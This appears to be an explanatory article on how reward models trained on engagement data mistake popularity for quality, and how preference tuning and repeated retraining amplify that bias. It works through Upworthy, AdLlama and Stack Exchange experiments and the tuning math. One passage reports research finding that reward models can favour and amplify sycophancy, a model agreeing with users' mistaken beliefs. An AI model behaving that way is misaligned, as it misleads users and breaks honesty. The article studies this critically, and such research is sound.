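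Positivity, also called overlap, means that every relevant combination has some chance of appearing in the data. If texts naming group A always got the prominent slot and other texts never did, the log would contain a 2-point gap but no pair that could separate the effect of the name from the effect of the slot. Recording the slot would not help, since it would carry the same information as the name.

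Positivity cannot literally hold for language, because almost every long text is unique. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a person's judgment depends on a smaller set of underlying features, such as accuracy or tone, and require overlap among those. A reward model's training data does not have to include a particular sentence, but it does have to include, for example, accurate text that is informal and formal text that is inaccurate.

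In an experiment on confounding, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied how closely a user's aim was tied to the type of prompt the user wrote. One kind of user might want the most helpful answer and write everyday requests, while another wants the safest answer and writes risky ones. If aim and prompt type usually match, a reward model can predict most preferences by learning a rule for each type of prompt and ignoring the user's aim. These rules fail when a safety-minded user writes an everyday request. When they tied aim and prompt type together completely, accuracy on these mismatched cases fell below 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

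A test on ordinary data would not have revealed the failure. Held-out examples from the same users as the training examples have the same correlation between users' aims and their prompts, so the rule that fails on mismatched users works well on them. Similarly, a reward model that favors group A's name will predict future clicks better than one that does not, as long as the site keeps assigning slots in the same way.

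Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also tried an adversarial model. A reward model first converts a prompt and answer into a list of numbers, called a representation, and computes the score from it. In adversarial training, a second network is trained to predict the user's aim from the representation, and a technique called gradient reversal adjusts the representation to make those predictions less accurate. The goal is to base the score on information about the answer that does not depend on which users wrote the prompt.

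Such causally motivated designs can make a reward model more robust, but they need data in which users with different aims send the same types of prompt. If each aim always occurs with its own type of prompt, removing every trace of the aim also removes information about the prompt type that the reward model needs. Training the adversary also requires labels for whatever is to be hidden, so a company that has never recorded users' aims, or which groups a text concerns, cannot train one.

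*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) develops the adversarial idea further. It splits the representation into a part meant to hold the causes of people's preferences and a part meant to hold everything else, then uses gradient reversal to remove anything that predicts the reward from the second part. Its experiments cover mathematical reasoning and open-ended dialogue, with answer length and flattery as the known false cues. Popularity differs from both because it depends on facts outside the text, such as where a site displayed the answer, which a developer cannot learn from the answer itself.

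### The Upworthy test

Despite these problems, *CausalRM*, by Wang, Pan and colleagues, recommends learning rewards from clicks, copies and upvotes, which cost less than feedback from hired annotators. It is hard to measure how much relying on such records harms a reward model, because most companies don't know which text would have won a fair test. Loghmani avoided this problem by using data from Upworthy, which ran thousands of randomised experiments on its headlines.

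The full archive has 32,487 experiments. Loghmani kept the 17,682 in which the headline varied but the image did not, then trained reward models in two ways. The experimental version learned from pairs of headlines tested in the same experiment. For the observational version, Loghmani picked one headline at random from each training experiment and discarded the others, leaving the kind of record that a site without experiments would have.

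Both versions used Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters, to turn each headline and a summary of its article into a list of numbers. Training then fitted a small scoring layer on top. Both versions had the same final test of 8,387 pairs of headlines from held-out experiments.

| | Experimental version | Observational version |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 24,842 pairs, covering 27,745 headlines | 7,285 single headlines |
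| What the model learned to predict | Which headline in a pair won | The click rate of one headline |
| Training loss | Logistic loss | Squared error |
| AUC on held-out pairs | 0.82 | 0.74 |

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model's scores separate winners from losers. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. An AUC of 0.74 therefore means the single-headline records contained a good deal of information about wording, even though they included no direct comparisons.

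Confounding may not explain all of the 0.08 gap, because the two versions differed in other ways that could have contributed to it. The observational version learned from only 26% as many headlines, and it learned to predict click rates using a different loss from the one used for pairs. The experimental version also had cleaner labels, because Loghmani kept only pairs with a statistically significant difference in click rate, and the test pairs had passed the same filter. A fairer comparison would use the same number of headlines and the same loss for both versions, but train one on pairs of headlines from the same experiment and the other on pairs from different experiments.

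Larger Pythia models did better in both versions, but the gap between the versions stayed about the same. Model size alone did not make up for the difference in the data, at least within this family.

Loghmani's results on regularisation are better evidence that confounding did some harm. Regularisation here is a penalty of strength λ (separate from β) on large weights in the scoring layer, which stops the layer from fitting every detail of the training data. Developers normally choose the λ that gives the lowest error on validation data, a portion of the records set aside for this purpose. The observational version had its lowest validation error at a λ of 18,000, but it ranked the experimental test pairs best at 50,000, almost three times as strong.

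The two values can differ because the validation data share the log's distortions. Upworthy's average click rate varied by month, and the monthly averages in the training and validation data had correlations of 96% to 97%. A model that learns which months had high click rates therefore predicts the validation click rates better. The input included each article's date, so the scoring layer could learn this pattern directly. But two headlines from the same experiment ran at the same time, so knowing the month does not help rank them.

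To check whether the models had learned the monthly pattern, Loghmani correlated their average predictions for each month with the monthly click rates in the training data. The correlation was high under moderate regularisation and fell under stronger regularisation. The models performed best on the test data when regularisation was well above the level at which the correlation fell. This result held across model sizes, and larger models generally needed a stronger penalty. When Loghmani kept the penalty strength λ fixed, increasing model size eventually made the rankings worse.

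A company that has only logs would not know to choose 50,000, because finding that value takes experimental data. Strong regularisation also weakens all the patterns that the scoring layer could learn, including patterns of good writing, so it helps only if it weakens the misleading ones more.

Monthly variation in click rates may partly reflect headline quality. As Loghmani points out, Upworthy's editors may have changed over time, and a month with better editors would have higher click rates because its headlines were better. Removing all the monthly variation would then remove some information about quality.

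The test may also understate the problem on other sites. Loghmani chose the surviving headlines at random, and each one's click rate came from randomly assigned viewers. The records therefore mix the effects of headlines with those of time and topic, but no headline was favored with better slots or more interested readers within an experiment. In ordinary logs, click rates are often skewed by that kind of favoritism as well.

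### Meta's AdLlama

AdLlama, an ad-writing model, is a larger example. Jiang and colleagues trained it on clicks, starting from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, one of Meta's open models. It suggests new versions of an advertiser's text, and the advertiser decides which to use.

The matched pairs used in training came from Multiple Text Optimization, an older Meta tool that let advertisers enter several versions of the text for one ad. Jiang and colleagues kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters. Both texts in a pair belong to the same ad, so the effects of the product, the picture and the intended audience cancel in the outcome equation. For example, a pair from a restaurant cannot teach the reward model that restaurants get more clicks than estate agents.

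The researchers also trained a reward model on single texts and their click rates. It was worse at ranking similar texts. Confounding could be a reason, because raw click rates also reflect the image and the industry, but the switch from pairs to single texts again changed the training task too. A model that learns to predict click rates may use much of its capacity on large differences between products and little on small differences in wording.

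Even well-matched pairs can be mislabeled because recorded click rates are noisy. Suppose two versions of a text have true click rates of 3.1% and 3.3%, and each gets the minimum of 2,000 views. Random variation would give the worse version the higher recorded rate in roughly 36% of such pairs. Even a perfect judge of wording would disagree with the labels on those pairs, which is one reason to be cautious about interpreting the reward model's 57% accuracy. That figure is also hard to compare with the Upworthy results, since Loghmani tested only on pairs with clear winners.

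Averaging over 7 million pairs cancels out noise, but it doesn't remove any systematic differences between the audiences that Meta's delivery system chose for the two texts. Identical targeting criteria determine only who may see an ad, and the system then selects from those people. MarTech's *Responsive ads come to Facebook with Multiple Text Optimization* describes a system that serves whichever combination of texts is predicted to perform best. Jon Loomer's *How Many Primary Text Variations Should You Provide?* quotes a message in Meta's ad-building interface that says more text options help "personalize your ad for each person who sees it". Jiang and colleagues describe the click rate as a summary of how an ad interacts with both the delivery system and users.

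*Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) describes how an ad test can mislead a landscaper who compares an ad about beautiful gardens with one about saving water. The platform shows the water-saving ad to more people interested in nature, who may be more inclined to click on any landscaper's ad. The landscaper sees only the combined results and cannot tell whether a difference in clicks came from the message or the audience.

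Invented numbers show that the wrong ad can win. Suppose nature lovers click on the beauty ad 6% of the time and on the water ad 5% of the time, while everyone else clicks at rates of 2% and 1.5%. The beauty ad is better with both audiences. But if the platform shows the beauty ad to an audience with 20% nature lovers and the water ad to one with 80%, the overall click rates are

$$\text{beauty}: 0.2\times 6\%+0.8\times 2\%=2.8\%$$

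$$\text{water}: 0.8\times 5\%+0.2\times 1.5\%=4.3\%$$

A reward model trained on this pair would learn to prefer the water ad.

Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, studied how far audiences differ in practice. Most of them work for Meta, which gave them access to data that advertisers can't see. They examined 181,890 A/B tests in which advertisers compared campaigns, and measured how much the people who saw each campaign differed in age, gender, other characteristics, and a 72-number profile that Meta keeps of each user's interests and behaviour. To put the differences on one scale, they divided each by the standard deviation of the characteristic, and treated values above 0.20 as meaningful.

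Across all the tests, 22% of the differences exceeded 0.20. Some of this reflects advertisers' choices, because many tests compared campaigns with different goals, audiences or budgets. Burtch and colleagues therefore looked separately at tests in which these settings were the same. In those tests, 14.4% of the differences still exceeded 0.20 when the goal was a conversion, such as a purchase, and 5.07% did when the goal was to make people aware of a product. A conversion goal leads the system to show each ad to likely buyers, while an awareness goal leads it to reach as many people as possible. In tests that randomly withheld an ad from some users, only 0.16% of the differences between the two groups exceeded 0.20.

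These figures make it likely that AdLlama's training pairs contain some differences in audience, but they don't show how large those differences are. Burtch and colleagues compared whole campaigns, not versions of the text within a single ad, and changing the text may affect the system's choice of audience less than changing the image or offer. But their tests randomly assigned each user to a campaign before the delivery system made its selection. A tool that picks a text for each viewer may not have that restriction, so its audiences could differ more.

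The effect on a reward model depends on whether texts with the same words keep reaching the same people. If the system shows frequent clickers the texts that mention discounts, across thousands of unrelated ads, the reward model will learn to treat a discount as a sign of good writing. Mentioning a particular group could raise or lower a text's score in the same way. No published test of AdLlama has examined that possibility.

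Despite any such errors, AdLlama raised click rates from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative increase of 6.7%, in Meta's randomised experiment in early 2024. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 13% for this increase, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. Alternative statistical models gave similar results, and the number of times people saw the ads did not change detectably.

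However, the experiment tested the whole product, so better wording is only one possible source of the gain. The delivery system still chose who saw each ad. AdLlama's texts could have persuaded the same people to click more often, or helped the system find people who were already more likely to click. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, which gave the system more texts to choose from. Advertisers may welcome clicks from any of these sources, but the rise in clicks does not show that the reward model had separated good writing from a favourable audience, because a model that had learned both could produce the same rise.

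Separating the effect of wording from the effect of audience would require training pairs shown to similar audiences. Burtch and colleagues found no sign of audience imbalance in tests with identical settings, an awareness goal, a single fixed image in each ad and about one view per person. Similar tests that varied the text instead of the image would come close to isolating the effect of wording. But only three of the 181,890 tests met those four conditions, and a search covering two years found just 17 more.

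## Why tuning can exceed the bias in its data

A reward model that mistakes popularity for quality may overrate some texts only slightly. Tuning can turn this error into a large change in what the language model writes, because the change depends on the error divided by the penalty strength β, which developers usually set well below 1.

### The formula for the tuned model

Reward-based tuning maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. For a single prompt, this problem has an exact solution, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, the task is to choose the probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximise

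$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

while keeping their sum equal to 1. To enforce that condition, add the term $\mu\big(\sum_y\pi(y)-1\big)$, where $\mu$ is a number still to be found. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

$$r(y)-\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\right]+\mu=0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ and putting the prompt back gives the optimal tuned model:

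$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all possible texts, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Tuning therefore multiplies each text's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and then divides by $Z(x)$. DPO has the same optimum.

When comparing two texts, $Z(x)$ cancels out:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\times e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

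Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either of two equally good titles, but the reward model wrongly scores one of them 0.1 higher. At β = 0.1, the odds become $e^{1}$, or 2.7 to 1, so the tuned model writes the favoured title about 73% of the time. At β = 0.05, the odds are $e^{2}$, or 7.4 to 1, and it writes that title about 88% of the time.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a text with a lead of 0.1 wins only 52.5% of comparisons. The table shows how often the tuned model would write the favoured text at this lead and two larger ones, again starting from 50/50. The middle row is the slot example from the previous section, where texts naming group A won 70% of their pairs even though the name had no effect on readers.

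| Comparisons won | Lead in reward | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 52.5% | 0.10 | 51.2% | 52.5% | 73.1% | 88.1% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 60.4% | 70% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 66.7% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

At β = 1, the tuned model reproduces the win rate exactly. A lower β exaggerates the win rate, and a higher β moderates it.

The effect of a given β also depends on the scale of the reward. If a reward model predicts click rates directly, the texts in the slot example score 0.044 and 0.036. At β = 0.1, that lead of 0.008 changes a 50/50 split to only 52/48. If the company expresses the same rates as percentages, the lead is 0.8 and the favoured text's share rises to 99.97%. The data and the mistake are the same in both cases, but the lead divided by β is a hundred times larger when the rates are percentages.

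*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves more generally that a finite ratio of reward lead to β can produce any degree of concentration short of total. The theorem covers the KL penalty and a related one based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If two texts start out equally likely, one needs a reward lead of 4.6 times β to reach a 99% share. At β = 0.1, that is a lead of 0.46, which corresponds to a win rate of 61%.

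### How a majority becomes near-unanimous

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, applied the formula to groups of people who disagree. If a share $p$ of raters prefers text $y$ to the alternative, a reward model that fits their choices perfectly makes $e^{r(y)}$ proportional to $p$, so the optimal tuned model satisfies

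$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$$

According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the preference shares to a power between 10 and 100. If 80% of raters prefer one text and 20% the other, a model tuned at β = 0.1 favors the majority's choice by odds of $4^{10}$, or about a million to one, and so writes it 99.9999% of the time.

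This can happen without confounding. Suppose the company shows every user on the invented site, where 80% of users belong to a majority group, a text on each topic, and each user picks the topic their group prefers. Topic A wins 80% of the comparisons, which accurately reflects what users want. A model tuned on those comparisons at β = 0.1 would almost never write about topic B, although 20% of users prefer it.

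The same thing happens with more than two options. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey about the best way to reduce income inequality, in which four policies get 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% support. They prove a version of the formula for several options. If the reference model gives all four policies equal probability, the tuned model gives the leading policy a probability of over 99.99% at β = 0.1.

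Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, relies on the fact that the KL penalty does two jobs. It can be written as

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})-H(\pi)$$

where $H(\pi)=-\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi(y)$ is the entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many texts. The cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})=-\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is high when the tuned model writes texts the reference model considers unlikely. Standard tuning gives both parts the weight β. Soft Preference Learning keeps β for the cross-entropy but gives the entropy its own weight α, so the optimum becomes

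$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,p^{1/\alpha}$$

Setting α = β gives ordinary tuning. With α = 1, the raters' shares are no longer raised to a high power, so an 80/20 preference stays 80/20 if the reference model has no preference of its own.

Slocum and colleagues tested Soft Preference Learning on Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The usual way to get more varied text from a tuned model is to raise the temperature, which makes the probabilities of possible next tokens more even, but high temperatures soon produce nonsense. Across nine combinations of quality and diversity measures, Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than DPO at raised temperatures. It also helped on hard mathematics problems when the model had many attempts at each, but standard DPO did best on easy and medium ones.

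Quality still fell when α was high, and Slocum and colleagues got the best results from intermediate values. One of their demonstrations set α to 0.2, twice β. By the formula, that setting still turns an 80% preference into a 99.9% preference, so a practical version of the remedy may leave much of the exaggeration in place. Even setting α to 1, which stops the exaggeration, would not remove the bias already in the data. If texts naming group A win 70% of comparisons because of their position on the page, the tuned model will prefer them 70% of the time.

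Exaggerating the majority's preference can also be useful. If 80% of raters choose the correct answer to a factual question and 20% choose a wrong one, a model that reproduced this split would be wrong a fifth of the time. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that favouring the majority can help when disagreement comes from random error. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the dataset for their main chat experiment, and much of that may be random error. But the tuning algorithm receives only a reward, so it exaggerates a preference that comes from an answer's prominent slot just as it exaggerates one that comes from the answer being correct.

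### Imbalance in the reference model

A skew can also come from the reference model. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that tuning misrepresents people's preferences even when the reward model captures them perfectly and β is 1. In that case, the tuned model's odds of producing one text rather than another are the reference model's odds multiplied by the odds that raters prefer that text.

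Suppose 60% of raters prefer an answer about topic A to one about topic B, and the reference model writes the answer about A nine times as often, perhaps because A was more common in its training data. Tuning multiplies the 9-to-1 odds by 60/40, or 1.5, giving 13.5 to 1, so the tuned model writes about A 93% of the time. If the reference model instead writes about B nine times as often, the tuned model writes about A only 14% of the time, although most raters prefer the answer about A.

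In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the reference model gives one of the two answers a probability of exactly zero, and no finite reward can bring it back. If the probability is merely tiny, the answer needs a very large lead in reward to recover. They found reference probabilities close to this extreme in two open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For randomly generated pairs of answers, the reference model often put nearly all the probability on one answer, while the reward model's preferences were more even. Length may be a cause, since an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and usually shrinks as the answer gets longer. Two long answers with the same opinion can also have very different probabilities, so these pairs don't show that the reference model is biased against a viewpoint.

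Xiao and colleagues' remedy, preference matching, drops the reference model and adds only an entropy term to the reward $r$, which makes the tuned probabilities proportional to $e^{r}$. For OPT-1.3B, this produced gibberish. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, rose to 2,344, versus about 7 after standard tuning. Most strings of tokens are meaningless, and a reward model not trained on them does not reliably give them low scores. Xiao and colleagues then applied the entropy term only where the reference model's probability exceeded a threshold. This reduced the mismatch between the tuned model's and the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. But in the Llama test behind the 29% figure, answers also more than doubled in average length and their entropy fell, so the closer match did not make the text more varied.

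Both papers trace the problem to the KL penalty, but removing the penalty would make the problem worse. Xiao and colleagues prove that without any penalty, the optimal model would write only the majority's choice, even if preferences were split 51/49. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to concentrate to maximising average reward, and a KL penalty works against that pressure. Changing the form of the penalty may not help either. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds that measuring the divergence in the opposite direction also tends to favour concentrated outputs when the penalty is weak.

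### Traits that many texts share

A company concerned about bias usually wants to know how often the model mentions a group, rather than how often it writes one particular sentence. Adding up the formula over all texts that mention group A gives

$$\frac{P^*(A)}{1-P^*(A)}=\frac{P_{\text{ref}}(A)}{1-P_{\text{ref}}(A)}\times\frac{M_A}{M_{\text{other}}}$$

where $P(A)$ is the share of texts that mention the group, $M_A$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's texts that mention it, and $M_{\text{other}}$ is the same average over its other texts. The share rises if $M_A$ is larger and falls if it is smaller.

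In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove an equivalent condition for any trait and apply it to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users' mistaken beliefs. For each question in which a user expressed such a belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored the answers with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had a higher average reward.

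Shapira and colleagues then generated several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward, which shifts the output towards higher-reward answers without retraining the model. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy increased on questions where the reward was higher for agreement and decreased where it was higher for correction. At least for this kind of selection, the reward therefore predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall. A similar test for engagement data would compare rewards for texts that differ in the group they mention.

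Comparing average rewards may not be enough to predict how tuning changes a group's share of texts, because $M_A$ averages $e^{r/\beta}$, which gives great weight to a few very high scores. Suppose half the texts about group A score 0.2 and half score −0.2, while all other texts score 0. The average reward is 0 for both kinds. But at β = 0.1, $M_A$ is $(e^{2}+e^{-2})/2$, or about 3.8, and $M_{\text{other}}$ is 1, so tuning would raise a 50% share for group A to 79%. If engagement varies more for one topic than for others, a reward model may score that topic's texts more variably too. Tuning could then increase the topic's share even though its texts score no higher on average.

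### The "Happy Monday!" experiment

These formulas describe a perfectly optimised model, which real training only approximates. Loghmani's experiment with Monday greetings lets us compare the formulas with a language model tuned on real votes.

It adapts a method that Askell and colleagues described in 2021. They treated the scores of Stack Exchange answers as preferences, trained a model to favour the higher-scoring answer to each question, and then fine-tuned it with human feedback, which could correct some of what it had learned from the votes. Loghmani left out the human feedback to see what happens when a company has only the votes.

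The data came from Academia Stack Exchange, where people discuss university life. After removing long texts and questions with a single answer, Loghmani had 33,194 answers to 14,319 questions. Users wrote 4,937 of these answers (14.9%) on a Monday, and Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of each. The greeting doesn't reflect an answer's quality, so any advantage it gains from the votes must come from the day or from chance.

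Loghmani used answers to 5,000 of the questions for supervised fine-tuning and set aside 3,000 questions for testing. The rest supplied 11,886 pairs for DPO, at most ten per question. The model was SmolLM2-Instruct, which has only 360 million parameters, and β was 0.1. Loghmani fine-tuned it five times with different random seeds and had each version answer the test questions five times.

The formula makes a rough prediction for DPO. In pairs with exactly one Monday answer, that answer won 958 times and lost 887 times. A reward that fits this record gives the greeting a lead of ln(958/887), or 0.077. At β = 0.1, the odds of writing it should then be multiplied by

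$$\left(\frac{958}{887}\right)^{10}\approx 2.16$$

After supervised fine-tuning, "Happy" appeared in 13.7% of answers, or odds of 0.159. Multiplying those odds by 2.16 gives 0.343, a predicted rate of about 25.5%. The table compares the predictions for both words with the results.

| Model | Answers with "Happy" | Answers with "Monday" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Base model | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 13.7% | 9.1% |
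| After DPO | 21.2% | 11.8% |
| Predicted after DPO | 25.5% | 17.7% |

The prediction has the right direction for both words and roughly the right size for "Happy", but it is much too high for "Monday", whose odds rose by a factor of 1.3 instead of the predicted 2.2. Training may have stopped short of the optimum, since it made at most four passes through the pairs. The calculation also assumes that the model learned a reward for the greeting separately from everything else in the answers.

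The apparent success with "Happy" is weak support for the theory, because raising a ratio to the tenth power makes the prediction very sensitive to a few votes. Switching 20 of the 1,845 pairs against Monday would lower the prediction to 18%, and switching 20 the other way would raise it to 35%.

The skew in the pairs is close to what chance would produce. If Monday answers had no advantage, the difference between wins and losses would have a standard deviation of about 43, so the observed difference of 71 has a z-score of about 1.65. A difference at least that large, in either direction, would occur about one time in ten. This calculation overstates the evidence for a real skew, because it treats the pairs as independent when several can share an answer. The model could still learn a chance skew because it trained on these pairs, but the experiment would then show DPO exaggerating an accident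 of the sample and would be less informative about the effects of weekly traffic. The site's average scores are better evidence of a real weekly pattern, because they are clearly higher for Monday answers than for Friday ones.

### Did the votes cause the increase?

DPO might have made the greeting more common even if Monday answers had won exactly half of their pairs. Preference tuning often makes a model's output less varied overall. When Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-tuned model for short stories about a doctor and a family member, it kept using the same doctor's name and the same family relationship, though raters probably didn't care much about either.

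General sharpening of this kind can increase the share of an opening phrase that starts only one answer in seven, as long as no other opening is as common. Suppose "Happy" begins 13.7% of answers and 20 other openings begin 4.3% each. Raising every probability to the power 1.5 and rescaling, without using any information about votes, would increase the share of "Happy" to 22%, close to the 21.2% that Loghmani found.

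The difference in how often the model wrote "Happy" and "Monday" adds to the doubt. The training data contained the full greeting, so a model that had learned to favor it should write both words about equally often. Yet at least 4.6% of answers contained "Happy" without "Monday" after supervised fine-tuning, and at least 9.4% did after DPO. A stronger preference for a common opening word explains the larger increase in "Happy" at least as well as a preference for the greeting does.

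The increase in "Monday" may not be reliable. Loghmani reports that both increases are statistically significant, with p-values of 0.0034 for "Monday" and far less for "Happy". But these tests treat the 25 sets of answers from each stage as independent, although they come from only five trained models. If each model's sets gave nearly the same result for "Monday", the standard error after DPO would be about 1.8 percentage points instead of 0.8, compared with an increase of 2.7 points. The 7.5-point increase in "Happy" would probably still be significant.

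A control run could distinguish between the two explanations. Loghmani could add the greeting to a random seventh of the answers, regardless of the day, and have those answers win half of their pairs. Under the formula, the greeting's share would then stay near its level after supervised fine-tuning, whereas general sharpening would raise it as before. The paper doesn't include such a run. It reports a simulation in which popularity made team names more common in generated headlines, but that test used reinforcement learning and invented scores.

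The experiment therefore shows that DPO can make an irrelevant word, "Happy", more common than in the training data, although the full greeting remained rarer than in the data. The experiment does not show how much of the increase in either word came from the votes.

### When tuning copies or shrinks a skew

Supervised fine-tuning does not optimize a reward, so with enough data the model's answers should approach the frequencies in its examples. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measured how often two of a model's answers to the same prompt match, divided by the rate for human answers. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are too uniform. Before fine-tuning on responses to three large social surveys, three of four models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After enough fine-tuning, all four were close to 1. On programming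 problems, where the study measured similarity rather than exact matches, the models' ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved towards 1.

A model can match the variety of human answers and still give groups the wrong shares. For example, a model that writes about topic A 70% of the time and topic B 30% has the same chance of repeating itself as one with the shares reversed. However, Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the error in variety shrinks to zero as the model's whole distribution approaches that of the data, and in that limit the group shares would be right too. With little data, the model can be too repetitive or too varied, so supervised fine-tuning can also exaggerate a skew in the data.

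Copying also preserves any skew from the selection of examples. A model that perfectly imitated the titles of booked listings on the rental site would overuse "affordable" even if the training method exaggerated nothing.

Reward-based tuning doesn't change a skew when the reward is unrelated to it. If a topic makes up 70% of the reference model's output and every text has the same reward, the share stays at 70%. The share shrinks if texts on the topic win fewer than half of their comparisons with other texts. Suppose 70% of the examples are about topic A because a site displayed so many texts on it, but readers have tired of the topic and those texts win only 48% of comparisons with texts on other topics. At β = 0.1, the formula reduces A's share to about 51%. Stopping early also limits how far the model moves towards the optimum, but Xiao and colleagues point out that the optimum itself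 stays biased.

Random mistakes in the preference labels also have a moderating effect. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) distinguish these from shifts that push many judgments in the same direction. They focus on paid raters, whose choices might change under prolonged stress, and have proposed an audit but not yet measured the effect. Independent mistakes tend to average out as labels accumulate, while a persistent shift can pass into the reward and then into the tuned model.

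Random label noise does little to protect a tuned model from a strong skew in its data. If a random 20% of labels are reversed, a text that would have won 52.5% of comparisons wins 51.5%, and a model tuned at β = 0.1 writes it 65% of the time instead of 73%. A text that would have won 80% of comparisons wins 68%, but the tuned model still writes it 99.9% of the time.

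## How repeated retraining compounds the bias

A single round of tuning can exaggerate the skew in a log. Retraining creates a feedback loop because the next log contains users' reactions to the tuned model's texts. On the invented site, users click on some of the model's texts, and the company trains the next version on those clicks. If the first version writes more about topic A, the second log will contain more clicks on A even if users like every topic equally. A site that ranks texts by past clicks may then also place those about A higher.

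### A recurrence for the loop

Let $p_t$ be the share of texts from version $t$ of the model that name group A. Let $w$ be the selection factor, meaning how many times as likely a text that names A is to enter the next training set as a text that doesn't. If the next version copies the frequencies in its training set exactly, then

$$p_{t+1}=\frac{w\,p_t}{w\,p_t+(1-p_t)}$$

Each round multiplies the odds of naming A by $w$. A's share grows if $w$ is above 1, stays the same if $w$ is 1, and shrinks if $w$ is below 1.

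In the earlier slot example, texts that named group A had a higher click rate than other texts (4.4% versus 3.6%) only because the site gave them the prominent slot more often. If the company trains on every clicked text, $w$ is 4.4/3.6, or 1.22. A model that starts out naming group A in 50% of its texts does so in 55% after one round and 88% after ten, although readers never cared about the name.

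Now suppose a fraction $f$ of each training set comes from outside the loop, such as newly commissioned texts that no user's click selected, and a share $q$ of those texts name the group. The recurrence becomes

$$p_{t+1}=f\,q+(1-f)\,\frac{w\,p_t}{w\,p_t+(1-p_t)}$$

The table uses $w=1.22$ and balanced outside data, with $q=50\%$.

| Outside data | After 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 | Long run |
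|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 55.0% | 73.2% | 88.1% | 98.2% | 100% |
| 20% | 54.0% | 62.9% | 66.1% | 67.0% | 67.1% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 54.8% | 54.9% | 54.9% | 54.9% |

With outside data, the share levels off, but it settles above 50% because each round's clicks keep pushing it up. If the outside data were skewed the same way, the share would settle even higher.

Correcting the log does not undo the bias from earlier rounds. Suppose the company starts assigning slots at random after round ten, so that $w$ falls to 1. With no outside data, the share stays at 88%, because the model keeps copying texts that already have the skew. With 20% balanced outside data, the distance from 50% shrinks by a fifth each round, and the share falls to about 62% after five more rounds and 54% after ten more.

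The selection factor can change over time. It falls if readers tire of a topic and rises if more common topics get better positions or if readers come to like what they often see. Reward-based tuning with a low β can also make the factor much larger than the difference in clicks.

### Experiments on models trained on their own output

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, analyse a more general recurrence, in which users choose among many kinds of output and their tastes drift towards what the model shows them. An earlier paper, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024), proved that when users' choices supply the training data, the average reward rises and its variance collapses. Wei and colleagues prove that when tastes drift and no outside data is added, an output that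 starts with a large enough lead, both in the model and in users' tastes, eventually replaces all others, so the output that remains depends on the starting conditions.

In one experiment, an image generator was repeatedly retrained, with an image classifier standing in for users. When the simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of the images to over 95% in 20 rounds, and cats took over in the same way when the users initially preferred cats. When 90% of each training set came from a balanced collection of real photographs, all ten image classes kept close to equal shares with either initial preference.

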